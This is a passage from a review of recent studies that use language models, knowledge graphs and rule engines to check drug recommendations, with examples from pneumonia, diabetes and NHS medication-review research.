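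Zhang and colleagues built a knowledge graph from pneumonia guidelines, including the 2016 Chinese guideline for adults who catch the disease outside hospital. The graph has 1,637 entities, such as drugs, bacteria, symptoms and levels of kidney function, and 2,077 relations. The relation types include "recommended for", "contraindicated in", "dose adjustment for", "not recommended with" and "covers pathogen". The graph stores each relation with the guideline paragraph or clause it came from, so a doctor who doubts a relation can read the original wording.

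Attaching a passage to each link makes wrong links easier to find, but they can still be common. In *A multi-agent GraphRAG framework for pharmacotherapy safety verification in clinical decision support*, Ryzhenko, Burlaka and colleagues (2026) had five language models extract links from 12 short medical texts, with a second step to criticise and correct the results. The average F1 score was about 0.60. Most models scored close to zero on risks and drug interactions, which are the links a safety check needs most, though 12 texts is a very small sample.

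In *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate good links from bad ones in a graph of Chinese diabetes guidelines by scoring each link on whether it had a permitted form and how well the source passages supported it. Using the scores to select and label evidence cut omissions of required guidance from 16.3% to 5.3% and conflicting answers from 16.3% to 2.7%. But the scores had an AUC of only 0.748, so a bad link would outscore a good one about a quarter of the time. They are useful for ranking evidence but too weak to decide which links may block a prescription. Zhang and colleagues describe no clinical review of their 2,077 links.

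### A patient with poor kidney function

Suppose a 76-year-old man comes into hospital with a fever, a cough and pneumonia on his X-ray, and his blood tests show severely reduced kidney function. The system receives his admission note and seven liver and kidney test results.

1. **Similar patients.** A language model summarises his case under fixed headings and grades each abnormal result as mild, moderate or severe. A second program converts the summary into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for past patients, and retrieves the five closest cases with their antibiotics.
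2. **Guideline links.** LightRAG picks out specific search terms, such as "kidney impairment", and broader ones, such as "dose adjustment". It matches the specific terms to entities and the broad ones to relations, adds the entities one link away, and returns their descriptions with excerpts from the guideline.
3. **Rules.** The system adds the clinicians' rules to the prompt. They cover severity, likely bacteria, drugs that shouldn't be combined, and limits for patients with poor liver or kidney function.
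4. **Recommendation.** The model reasons through all of this and produces a list with each drug's name, dose, frequency and route.

Ideally, the model reads the levofloxacin link and recommends a longer gap between doses. But LightRAG searches before the model has chosen a drug, so it may return the kidney advice for a different antibiotic. If the five similar patients had healthy kidneys and took levofloxacin every day, the model could copy their dose.

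### How much the graph added

The study used the records of 331 patients from two Beijing hospitals. Of the 233 at Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, 70 formed the internal test set. The 98 at Beijing Friendship Hospital formed the external test set. Two respiratory physicians chose a reference treatment for each patient after reviewing the admission record, the test results and the antibiotics ordered.

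The F1 scores below measure how closely the recommended drugs match the reference treatment. For "drug and dose", the frequency and route must also match, and the dose must be within 5% of the reference dose.

| Model and test set | Drug, model alone | Drug, full system | Drug and dose, model alone | Drug and dose, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, internal | 0.491 | 0.811 | 0.408 | 0.754 |
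| GPT-4o, internal | 0.294 | 0.771 | 0.206 | 0.726 |
| GLM-4.6, internal | 0.379 | 0.710 | 0.332 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek-V3, external | 0.416 | 0.861 | 0.313 | 0.850 |

These are large gains, though all three models are more than a year old and newer ones would probably need less help. The external result is also less impressive than it looks, because quinolones, the class that includes levofloxacin, made up 79 of the 110 antibiotic entries at that hospital. If the reference treatments had the same mix, a program that recommended a quinolone to everybody would have named the right class for up to 79 of the 98 patients. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that prescribing there was simpler and more concentrated, but they didn't test such a program. They also note that their prompt listed drugs in order of common use, which may have steered the model towards the usual choice.

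To separate the effects of the three components, they ran DeepSeek-V3 on the 70 internal patients with every combination of them. To see what the graph contributed, we can group their results by which of the other two components the model already had.

| What the model already had | Drug, without graph | Drug, with graph | Drug and dose, without graph | Drug and dose, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
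| Nothing | 0.491 | 0.645 | 0.408 | 0.564 |
| Similar patients | 0.625 | 0.743 | 0.566 | 0.647 |
| Rules | 0.723 | 0.716 | 0.623 | 0.595 |
| Rules and similar patients | 0.784 | 0.811 | 0.712 | 0.754 |

The graph helped a good deal when the model had no rules but made little difference when it did, most likely because the clinicians' rules already contained most of what the model needed from the guideline. With rules but no similar patients, adding the graph lowered the scores slightly. Removing the graph from the full system lowered the drug-choice score by 0.027, equivalent to about two patients out of 70, and the confidence intervals with and without it overlap almost completely. Removing the similar patients lowered the score by 0.095, and removing the rules lowered it by 0.068. Some of the benefit of similar patients may come from local habits, since doctors' orders at the same hospital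 also informed the reference treatments.

The graph did not help remove unsuitable drugs in the full system, even though it contained many contraindications. About 84% of the recommended drugs were in the reference treatment when the system used the graph, compared with 85% when it didn't. The rules were much more effective, as the figure fell to 75% without them.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with ordinary text retrieval from the same guidelines. Where the graph improved results, the gains could have come entirely from giving the model guideline text rather than from the graph's links.

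### The errors that remained

Respiratory physicians reviewed 45 of the system's errors and judged 43 to be safe but less than ideal and two to be potentially unsafe. In both unsafe cases, the system did not adequately account for the patient's liver or kidney function when choosing the drug or dose, even though the prompt contained rules on this and the graph had a relation type for it. Accuracy for drug and dose was also lower in patients with liver or kidney impairment (0.706) than in the others (0.794), but the test set included only 27 impaired patients, so the gap could be due to chance.

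Two in 45 is about 4%, but the true share of unsafe errors could be as high as about 15%. The physicians didn't review the errors of the model working alone, so nobody knows whether the graph and rules reduced the number of dangerous recommendations or mainly of unusual ones.

### Informing the model and blocking the draft

The system that Zhang and colleagues built uses its graph only to supply constraints to the language model, which can overlook them. The rules are sentences in a prompt, and the graph returns text. No program compares the recommended drugs with the graph's "contraindicated in" links, so the system can't block a draft that conflicts with them. The only automatic test checks the format of the model's list. If a program can't read the list, or the list is empty, the system prompts the model again, up to five times.

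Ryzhenko and colleagues penalise contraindicated drugs but don't block them. Their program scores each candidate drug by adding up its confidence in the links marking the drug as a treatment for the patient's conditions, then subtracting twice its confidence in any contraindications. In their example, ibuprofen gets 0.9 for headache and 0.8 for fever, minus 1.2 because the patient has gastritis, for a total of 0.5. A further penalty for the patient's high creatinine lowers the score to −1.6. But a drug with three certain benefits and one certain contraindication would score +1 and could still rank first. They call this a soft penalty and say that they haven't implemented absolute exclusion.

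*CORE-Acu* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an acupuncture system with a full veto. Its graph holds more than 1,200 prohibitions curated by experts, such as a needle point that practitioners traditionally avoid in pregnancy. After the model drafts a treatment, ordinary code checks whether any prohibition links a point in the draft to the patient's condition. If it finds one, it reports the conflict to the model, which tries again. The final treatments broke none of the rules in 1,000 cases, while GPT-4o broke them in 8.5%. As in Abdullah and colleagues' test of their DrugBank check, the same rules both blocked and scored the outputs, so the lack of violations shows only that the veto ran as intended.

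The pneumonia system could do the same with a short addition to its existing retry loop:

```
for each drug in the draft:
    for each "contraindicated in" link from that drug or its class:
        compare the link's condition with the patient's record
        if it is true:     send the draft back with the guideline passage
        if it is unknown:  hold the draft and ask for the missing fact
if the draft still fails after five attempts:
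    show it to the doctor as blocked
```

This lookup starts from the drug the model chose, so an earlier search that went in another direction can't make it miss a link. The names should also be easy to match, since the prompt already contains a list of drugs.

The conditions would take more work. A language model can read "severe kidney impairment" as written, but code needs a threshold, a unit and a test result. Ryzhenko and colleagues' extraction step can attach such a condition to a link, for example "only if eGFR is below 30". Clinicians would also have to approve every link that can block a drug. A false "contraindicated in" link would deny the drug to every patient with that condition, and links drawn from conflicting guidelines would contradict each other.

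Even then, the veto might have missed both unsafe recommendations. If the drug was acceptable and the dose too high, the relevant link is "dose adjustment for", and the code would need the maximum dose at each level of kidney function. Many dosing tables use creatinine clearance, which doctors usually estimate from a formula that includes body weight, but Zhang and colleagues had no reliable weights in their data.

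### Graph and text retrieval after surgery

The pneumonia study didn't compare a knowledge graph with text retrieval, but a study at the Mayo Clinic did. *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of answering questions from people recovering from surgery. One system looked up facts in a knowledge graph, another retrieved passages of text, and a hybrid did both. All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the same collection of postoperative advice. Three clinicians rated the answers to 250 questions without knowing which system had written each one, and the majority rating was used.

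| Questions | Graph alone | Text retrieval alone | Graph and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 250 | 56.0% | 94.8% | 96.8% |
| 200 routine and 20 emergency questions | 50.9% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| The 20 emergency questions | 65.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 30 off-topic questions, where the system should decline | 93.3% | 83.3% | 93.3% |

The graph alone did badly mainly because patients don't use its vocabulary. Although the graph contained the facts, the lookup failed to match "Can I have a bath?" to an entity called "shower restrictions", or "my scar is itchy" to "wound pruritus". The graph also did badly on subjects that need several connected pieces of advice, and got every question about diet wrong, compared with 90% right on pain. It declined to answer less than 1% of the time, so nearly all its failures were poor answers that a patient might have followed. Prabha and colleagues built the graph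 with simple rules and didn't connect it to a standard medical vocabulary, though doing so would probably have helped.

The hybrid's two-point lead over text retrieval comes from five questions that the hybrid got right and text retrieval got wrong; the reverse never happened. If the systems were equally good, each of the five questions would be equally likely to favor either system, and the probability of all five favoring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. Correcting for the study's three comparisons raises this to 0.19, so the difference could be due to chance.

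The graph accounts for only part of that small lead. The totals imply that three of the five questions were off-topic, and Prabha and colleagues credit a separate rule-based filter, not the graph, for good refusals. That leaves a lead of two questions out of the 220 medical ones. Of the hybrid's 250 answers, 112 were word-for-word copies of the text-retrieval answers, because the designers had added a fallback to stop the hybrid from doing worse. They never tested the hybrid without this fallback. The hybrid averaged 10.7 seconds per question, compared with 4.6 for text retrieval.

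Graphs may help more when the answer depends on a contraindication or a laboratory threshold. On 30 questions about drug safety, Ryzhenko and colleagues found that graph retrieval scored 0.545 for accuracy and text retrieval 0.443 (p = 0.04). Some of the largest gains were on questions of this kind. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the graph had only 39 entities. Graph retrieval did worse than text retrieval when the program couldn't identify the drug in the question, much as the Mayo graph did with the bath.

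Neither hybrid nor text retrieval handled emergencies safely. Both failed to send a patient for urgent care when the symptom was a hot, swollen, painful leg, a typical sign of a clot, and again when it was a sudden loss of feeling in an arm. Prabha and colleagues recommend using strict keyword rules to direct such messages to emergency services before retrieval begins, and having a clinician review every answer before a patient sees it.

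## Turning diabetes drug guidelines into rules and finding where they conflict

A veto in the pneumonia system would block drugs based on links that a language model wrote. Most of the checks described so far also depend on rules that a person or a model took from a guideline. If a rule misstates the guideline, the checker repeats the mistake for every patient the rule applies to. Two rules can also match their guidelines but give opposite advice about the same patient. Xie and Du studied both problems in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs that lower blood sugar by making the kidneys pass more glucose into the urine. These drugs, whose names end in "gliflozin", also protect the heart and kidneys, so specialists in diabetes, heart disease and kidney disease have each written advice on them.

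### From a sentence to a rule

A program first picks out the drug recommendations, keeping only sentences that name both a group of patients and an action and use words such as "recommend" or "should". Three agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3.1, then work in sequence to translate each sentence. One such sentence, from the *Guideline for the Management of Diabetes Mellitus in the Elderly in China* (2024), is "for lowering blood glucose, dapagliflozin is not recommended when the eGFR is <45".

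1. **Terms.** The first agent finds the medical terms and looks up their standard codes. Here they are dapagliflozin, eGFR and, from the chapter heading, type 2 diabetes.
2. **Conditions.** The second agent turns the terms into statements that are true or false of a patient. It has nine operators for this, such as HAS for a diagnosis, ON for a current drug and VALUE for a measurement.
3. **Action.** The third agent combines the conditions and chooses an action from a fixed list. "Not recommended" becomes AVOID, which means that better alternatives exist. The list also has CONTRAINDICATE, for an absolute ban.

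A complete translation would look like this:

```
IF    the patient counts as older under the guideline
AND   HAS(type 2 diabetes)
AND   VALUE(eGFR) < 45
AND   the purpose is to lower blood glucose
THEN  AVOID(dapagliflozin)
```

The first two conditions come from the chapter heading, so an agent that reads only the sentence will miss them. The fourth is in the sentence but is awkward to code, because none of the nine operators is designed to represent the reason for a prescription.

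### What the translation loses

One author, trained in both medicine and data science, compared 565 of the pipeline's rules with the original text. A rule counted as correct only if every condition and the action matched exactly, and 80.1% met this standard. Xie and Du report 111 faulty rules and classify 109 of them.

| Error | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | 63 | A rule from a section on type 2 diabetes omits "has type 2 diabetes" |
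| Wrong or unrecognised drug | 23 | The model confuses one gliflozin with another |
| Wrong condition | 14 | The model drops an exclusion or turns "below" into "above" |
| Wrong action | 9 | "Should be considered" becomes "recommend" |

A rule that loses a condition applies to too many patients, and if the rule is a prohibition, it raises false alarms. Suppose a 70-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes, heart failure and an eGFR of 38, and a draft adds dapagliflozin for her heart. The Chinese guideline prefers SGLT2 inhibitors for older patients with diabetes and heart failure, and it advises against starting dapagliflozin only when the eGFR is below 25. The complete rule above doesn't apply to her because the drug isn't being given to lower her blood glucose. Without the fourth condition, the rule flags the drug, and a check that can veto drafts would block the treatment the guideline prefers.

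Dropping a condition from a recommendation rule leads to wrong approvals. One rule in Xie and Du's collection prioritizes SGLT2 inhibitors for patients with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. If the rule omitted type 2 diabetes, it would also support these drugs for a patient with type 1 diabetes, in whom they carry a greater risk of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

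The audit checked only the rules that the pipeline wrote, so it didn't count the recommendations that the pipeline missed. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) counted both in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 translate two cancer guidelines from NICE, the body that writes guidelines for England and Wales, and three clinicians graded the results. For lung cancer, 54.8% of the translations were correct when the model worked in three steps like Xie and Du's. A single prompt did about as well (58.2%) but left more recommendations untranslated. The most common fault was again a missing detail, such as the word "urgent". Results were better for pancreatic cancer, but the worked examples in the prompt came from that guideline, so the model had already seen some of the answers.

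One of those examples contains a mistake, which shows that rules written by people need checking too. NICE advises doctors to consider an urgent scan for people "aged 60 and over" with weight loss and certain other symptoms, but the example rule requires an age above 60, which excludes anyone who is exactly 60. The model's rule for the same recommendation has the right limit.

Gupta and colleagues also ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions, and the rules produced about 77% of the recommendations that were due. The results for individual patients show a failure that is not visible in the average score: one recommendation was due seven times and never appeared. Gupta and colleagues attribute most errors at this stage to patient facts that the model omitted or added.

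### Writing triage rules without a guideline

Sometimes there is no guideline to translate, as in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* (2026), Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues at Deakin University and Alfred Health in Melbourne tested whether language models could write the rules from what they had learned in training. The researchers compared the models' rules with those of PiMS, a system clinicians had built to monitor COVID-19 patients. PiMS has 41 rules that use a patient's symptoms and vital signs to assign green for low risk, red for high risk, "uncertain" for incomplete data, and amber for everything else.

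Sivasothy and colleagues tried six kinds of prompt:

- telling the model that it is a clinician
- giving it plain instructions
- asking it to reason step by step
- showing it examples of rules, taken from financial fraud detection
- combining the examples with step-by-step reasoning
- asking first for a clinical protocol, then for monitoring rules, then for code

When the prompts didn't list the facts that PiMS uses, only 6 of the 20 rule sets written from examples could run on its data, and they agreed with PiMS at most 26.4% of the time. The team then listed the facts and ran each prompt ten times on each model. The table shows how often the resulting rules matched PiMS's verdicts on 3,277 assessments of 109 patients.

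| Model | Average agreement, worst prompt | Average agreement, best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38.4% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4 | 43.2% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 58.2% |
| Gemini | 31.6% | 70.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.9% | 66.6% |
| o1-mini | 44.7% | 62.9% |
| Grok-4 | 36.3% | 81.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.4% | 70.9% |

No prompt was best for every model, and the same prompt could give very different rules from one run to the next. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement ranged from 2.3% to 85.3%. All these models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. A hospital would still need to test the particular rule set it planned to use, because a model that does well on average can still produce a bad set.

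Agreement with PiMS doesn't guarantee correct triage. Nurses reviewed the PiMS verdicts and could override them, so their final decisions would have been a better standard. Sivasothy and colleagues also don't report how many verdicts were green, amber or red, so readers can't tell how well a program that always gave the most common colour would have done. The models' most worrying mistake, also seen in earlier cases, was that some of their rule sets failed to return "uncertain" when data were missing.

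Sivasothy and colleagues conclude that models can write a first draft, which clinicians must refine and validate. They expect this to save clinicians time but didn't measure whether it does. Clinicians can take a long time to find a rule missing from a draft they didn't write.

### How Z3 finds conflicts

Xie and Du corrected their faulty rules by hand before looking for conflicts. The 565 rules form 159,330 pairs, far too many for a person to compare, so they used the solver Z3.

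Suppose one rule has the condition *C*₁ and another has *C*₂, and one allows a drug that the other prohibits. In effect, Z3 answers three questions:

- Can a patient meet both conditions (*C*₁ ∧ *C*₂)?
- Can a patient meet only the first (*C*₁ ∧ ¬*C*₂)?
- Can a patient meet only the second (*C*₂ ∧ ¬*C*₁)?

If the first answer is no, the rules never apply to the same patient, so they can't conflict. If it is yes, the other two answers determine the kind of conflict.

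| Kind | Patients covered | Xie and Du's example | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Both rules cover exactly the same patients | With an eGFR below 15 or on dialysis, continue the SGLT2 inhibitor; in the same patients, stop it | 37 |
| Implication | One rule covers all the other's patients and more | Metformin is contraindicated below an eGFR of 30; avoid it below 45 | 115 |
| Local | The groups overlap, but each also includes other patients | Recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor in type 2 diabetes with kidney disease and an eGFR of 30 to 45; don't give one to patients with symptoms from low blood pressure | 2,442 |

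In the last example, each rule makes sense for a patient who has only diabetic kidney disease or only low blood pressure. A patient with both conditions gets contradictory advice, because the drug protects the kidneys in the long run but can lower blood pressure further now. *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* points out that guidelines are largely written as though each patient had a single condition, so such conflicts are to be expected.

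Xie and Du say that 90.6% of conflicts are local, but by their counts the share is 2,442 out of 2,594, or 94.1%. Adding to the total the 73 pairs of redundant rules they also found lowers the share to 91.6%, which still doesn't match. The discrepancy hardly matters, because local conflicts are the great majority by any of these figures.

A doctor can obey both rules in the metformin example by withholding the drug from a patient with an eGFR of 25, so the rules don't contradict each other. Xie and Du distinguish conflicts, where one rule allows what the other prohibits, from disagreements only about strength. However, their benchmark counts the two together for intrinsic and implication pairs.

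Many local conflicts may also be ordinary exceptions. Guidelines routinely recommend a drug for one condition and warn against it in another, and doctors are supposed to follow the warning when a patient has both. Fifty recommendations for a drug and 50 warnings about it could produce 2,500 conflicts without any specialists disagreeing. Xie and Du's formula leaves out pairs that meet a condition called "SpecPrior", which presumably means that the more specific rule takes priority, but they don't define it. The 2,442 pairs are best read as places where a program needs instructions about which rule takes priority. They don't measure how often guidelines contradict each other or how many patients are affected.

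### A benchmark made from the pipeline's output

Xie and Du assembled 226 pairs of rules to compare the pipeline with four language models working alone. Of these pairs, 97 conflict, 69 are redundant and 60 are unrelated. Without human corrections, the pipeline reached an F1 score of 0.861 for conflicts, while GPT-5, the best of the language models, reached 0.298. The published rates imply that the pipeline found about 87 of the 97 conflicts and raised 18 false alarms, while GPT-5 found 18 and raised 6. The gap was much smaller for redundant pairs, where the pipeline scored 0.729 and the best language model 0.616.

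The comparison favours the pipeline because Xie and Du built the benchmark from its output. Clinical experts corrected the labels, but they started from pairs the pipeline had proposed. If the pipeline had missed a recommendation, any conflict involving it would probably be missing from the benchmark too, and the pipeline's score would not fall. The benchmark also uses the pipeline's definition of a conflict, so a language model that classified the two metformin rules as compatible would be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

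The pipeline caught about 90% of the conflicts, which is also surprisingly high given the accuracy of its rules. If 80.1% of rules are correct and the errors are independent, both rules will be correct in only about 64% of pairs. Some errors don't hide a conflict. For example, if both rules omit "has type 2 diabetes", Z3 still finds that they overlap. But the way Xie and Du selected the pairs may also explain part of the result.

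Only 20 of the 97 conflicts are local, so the score is weak evidence about non-local conflicts, which are most of the total. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, and current models may find many more conflicts. A fairer test would have clinicians search a few guidelines for conflicts without seeing the pipeline's results, then count how many of the clinicians' conflicts each system finds.

### When two valid rules disagree

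When a checker finds that two sound rules conflict for a patient, it can rank the rules, show both or decline to give a verdict.

Ranking the guidelines gives the doctor a single answer, but someone has to choose the order. Putting the newest guideline first makes sense when the evidence has changed. Xie and Du describe older guidelines that rule out SGLT2 inhibitors below an eGFR of 30 and newer ones that lower the limit to 20 or 25. But they also found two guidelines from 2023 that contradict each other on empagliflozin at an eGFR of 30 to 45, a conflict that ranking by year can't resolve.

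Ranking conflicting rules by strength of evidence can be dangerous. The British *Joint Clinical Practice Guidelines for the Pharmacological Management of Hyperglycemia* recommend considering an SGLT2 inhibitor for everyone with type 2 diabetes, kidney disease and an eGFR above 20, with a grade of 1A, which marks strong evidence. They also advise against starting the drug in anyone with active foot disease, such as an infected ulcer, but this warning is based on expert opinion. A program that always applied the rule with stronger evidence would start the drug in a patient with an infected foot. A better default for a safety check is to let a warning override a general recommendation unless clinicians have decided otherwise for that pair of rules.

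Preferences can also determine which rule takes priority. In *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation*, Čyras and Oliveira (2019) combine the patient's preferences about treatments with the clinician's priorities among goals. In their example, one rule recommends aspirin to reduce clotting, and another advises against it because it can worsen bleeding in the gut. For a patient who is already bleeding, the program recommends aspirin if the patient insists on medication. If the patient has no preference and the clinician cares more about the bleeding, it advises against aspirin. The method is transparent, but a safety check shouldn't let a preference hide a serious warning. The paper illustrates the method with worked cases and doesn't test it on patients.

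Showing both rules leaves the decision to the doctor. *ROAD2H* (Domínguez, Prociuk and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that applies the same method to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, and is connected to a Serbian hospital's records. The system sorts conflicting recommendations into alternative care plans. For instance, guidelines offer two types of inhaler for mild disease, but one type, beta-agonists, can disturb the heart's rhythm in patients with heart disease. The system proposes one plan with the other inhaler and a warning about beta-agonists, and a second plan with a beta-agonist. The second plan avoids conflict only by leaving out the warning, so the doctor has to read the accompanying explanation to learn of the risk.

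Five lung specialists reviewed 20 simulated cases and agreed with one of the proposed plans 98% of the time. That is encouraging, but including an acceptable plan among several is easier than choosing the right one. The result also doesn't show how often a specialist would have rejected the other plans as unsafe.

A checker can also abstain by returning a verdict of "conflict" and holding the draft until a doctor decides. This suits intrinsic conflicts, such as whether to continue an SGLT2 inhibitor in a patient on dialysis, because nothing in the patient's record can settle them. Abstaining too often would add to alert fatigue, so the checker should abstain only when the draft contains the drug and the patient's record meets both conditions. This rules out most of the 2,442 pairs for any one patient.

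Doctors can often satisfy two conflicting rules by following one and then the other, an option that a program would miss if it applied only one of them. Under the British guideline, doctors should pause an SGLT2 inhibitor when a foot becomes infected and restart it only after the foot has healed and the specialist foot team has discussed the case. A doctor might likewise treat a kidney patient's low blood pressure first and start the drug later. A checker that showed both rules and the reasons for them would make this option easier to see than one that showed only "contraindicated".

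## Medication reviews in NHS general practice and errors that rules do not cover

A rule engine can catch only the errors that its rules describe, even if clinicians have corrected every rule and settled every conflict between guidelines. The share of errors it can catch depends on which mistakes language models make with real patients. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had a model review the medicines of patients in north-west England and sorted its failures by cause.

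### 277 patients and one clinician

The records came from NHS Cheshire and Merseyside and covered 2.1 million adults. The team chose 300 patients from a test set of 200,000. The first 100 had triggered a coded prescribing indicator, a rule that flags a risky pattern such as prescribing an anti-inflammatory painkiller to someone with a peptic ulcer. Another 100 had triggered none but were similar to the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their GP. For the last 100, the team ran the model on other patients without an indicator and picked 50 it flagged and 50 it cleared. The team then removed 23 patients with poor data, leaving 277.

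The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It received each patient's coded history in date order, without the GP's free-text notes, and couldn't consult guidelines or drug references. It listed the problems it found and proposed a remedy. An experienced clinician then marked each problem and remedy as right or wrong and added any problems the model had missed.

The clinician found problems that needed action in 206 patients, and the model flagged all of them, a sensitivity of 100%. It correctly cleared 59 of the 71 patients without such problems, a specificity of 83.1%. But it identified all the problems correctly in only 121 of the 206 patients, and its remedy was fully right in only 71 of them. Including the 59 patients it correctly cleared, 130 of its 277 reviews (46.9%) were fully correct.

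Even the 100% figure is probably too high, because the clinician could see the model's answers while judging the patients. The clinician agreed every time the model cleared a patient. But when Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient, it raised a flag in 37% of the repeat runs on patients it had initially cleared. Either many of those later flags were false alarms, or the clinician had agreed too readily the first time.

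### What the coded indicators added

The team had an AI coding assistant turn ten indicators from a published list of 56 into database queries, then dropped two queries that contained errors. The other eight had flagged 73 of the patients in the study, and the clinician agreed that the flagged problem needed action in 51 of them. The clinician agreed in all 15 cases involving two plain contraindications, but in only 5 of the 10 involving methotrexate without recent liver tests. In 20 of the 22 disputed cases, the clinician found another problem.

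The indicators found some problems that the model missed. In a separate analysis of 52 confirmed cases, the model identified the problem that the indicator had found in 43 and missed it in nine, although it had flagged all nine patients for other reasons. A hospital or practice that ran both checks would have caught those nine problems.

However, the eight indicators cover little of what can go wrong. They flagged about 2% of the 200,000 patients at any time from 2020 onwards. Among patients with no indicator, Normand and colleagues estimate that about 41% had a problem that needed action, though this estimate depends on the same clinician. Coding all 56 indicators would catch more of these problems but seems unlikely to catch them all.

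### Five ways to get a review wrong

The team found 178 failures in 148 patients and grouped them into five patterns. Factual errors (25 failures) are the easiest for a rule to catch. In one case, a 49-year-old man was taking 30 mg of citalopram, an antidepressant, and the model flagged the dose as too high, giving 20 mg as the maximum after age 45. The correct maximum for him was 40 mg, which a program could have found in a dosing table.

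In 51 failures, the model made an overconfident recommendation when it should have gathered more information. In one case, a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat had recently started verapamil, which can worsen heart failure. The model recommended stopping it immediately. But she was probably taking it to control her heart rate, so her doctor needed to know the reason and consider a safer replacement first. This was the only failure of the 178 that the reviewing clinician classed as potentially severe. Verapamil in heart failure is one of the eight coded indicators, so a rule engine would also have flagged the drug, but it would not have caught the danger of stopping it immediately.

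In 49 failures, the model applied a standard guideline to a patient for whom it was unsuitable. An 80-year-old woman with heart disease, kidney disease and severe frailty had stopped aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four, but the clinician thought stopping them was appropriate for someone near the end of her life. The model's plan would pass a check based on the heart guidelines. If the check also covered missing treatments, it would reject the better plan of leaving the drugs stopped.

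Another 30 failures came from misunderstanding how British healthcare works. One woman had prescriptions for ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg, and the model recommended stopping the smaller one as a duplicate. Her intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. A rule could avoid this mistake by adding up the doses and looking up the available strengths, but a simple rule against duplicates would repeat it.

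In the last 23, the model's plan had the right goal but included unsafe steps. One patient with type 2 diabetes was taking metformin and had an eGFR of 30 and a high HbA1c of about 9.2%. The model recommended stopping metformin without suggesting a replacement. The metformin rule from the first section would not flag this plan, since it only tests whether a draft starts the drug.

Normand and colleagues count some narrower kinds of failure within these patterns, which allows a rough estimate of how many a rule could catch.

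| Pattern | Failures | Simple rule or lookup | More elaborate rule | Mostly clinical judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Too confident | 51 | 9 | 0 | 42 |
| Guideline doesn't suit the patient | 49 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Misunderstanding of healthcare practice | 30 | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| Unsafe steps | 23 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| Total | 178 | 38 | 35 | 105 |

The nine in the second row are missed risks, such as methotrexate without the folic acid that should accompany it. The 19 appear to be duplicates. Of the unsafe steps, four abruptly stopped a drug that patients should come off gradually, 12 skipped a necessary first step, such as confirming high blood pressure with home readings, and four left the patient without a replacement treatment.

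On this count, simple rules could catch about a fifth of the failures and elaborate ones another fifth, though the boundaries are debatable. One failure in the third row was a recommendation to halve a dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents clots, because of a single blood result. The guideline also requires old age or low body weight, which a rule could easily check. But some apparent duplicates were dose changes in progress, which are hard to recognise from codes.

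A newer model might produce a different mixture of failures. The prompt explains some of the overconfidence, because it required the model to recommend specific actions and ruled out a bare referral to a specialist. The clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm and 43.5% only mild harm if a doctor had followed the advice without further review.

### Coding the exceptions

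A defender of rules can reply that exceptions can be written as rules too. If the statin rule ended with "unless the patient is on the palliative care register or severely frail", it wouldn't fire for the 80-year-old woman. The NHS study supports this reply in one respect. The prompt told the model to consider whether a patient was near the end of life, and explained that two prescriptions for one drug are often a normal way to reach a dose. The model still repeatedly got both wrong, whereas a coded exception would apply every time its conditions were met.

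A rule's conditions depend on the patient's record, which can be misleading. The model recommended stopping propranolol for a 41-year-old woman in the study because she had frailty codes for falls and dizziness. The clinician saw no sign of a continuing problem but found several entries about anxiety, which propranolol can relieve. An exception triggered by any frailty code would apply to her as well as to the 80-year-old. Patients' goals for treatment are also often not coded.

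Adding exceptions to a rule also increases the testing it needs. Five yes-or-no exceptions divide patients into 32 groups, and clinicians would have to decide whether the rule's advice is sensible for each. Any exception that suppresses a false alarm can also suppress a true one. One frail 83-year-old patient in the study had atrial fibrillation and took nothing to prevent clots. The clinician thought starting apixaban at once was too aggressive, but wanted someone to calculate the bleeding risk and discuss the choice with the patient. A frailty exception that switched the rule off would have prevented that discussion.

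Exceptions that are common and depend on reliable facts, such as tablet strengths, are therefore worth coding. For frailty and the goals of care, a rule could trigger a question for the doctor instead of a verdict. A language model could also search the notes for context, as HELIOT does for allergy warnings, but this would reintroduce some of the errors that the rules are meant to catch.

### Recognising a recommendation and following it

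Guidelines suit most patients, and a model that ignores them is often wrong. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how often models ignore guidelines. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and had a language model write a doctor-patient conversation for each one.

Each conversation is used for two tests. In the recognition test, the model reads the whole conversation and lists the guideline recommendations in it. In the adherence test, the conversation stops just before the doctor gives the recommendation, and the model writes the next reply. GPT-4o judges whether the reply reflects the recommendation. The team also had a model select 6,632 safety-critical items, where an omission, delay or mistake could lead to death or severe harm within hours or days.

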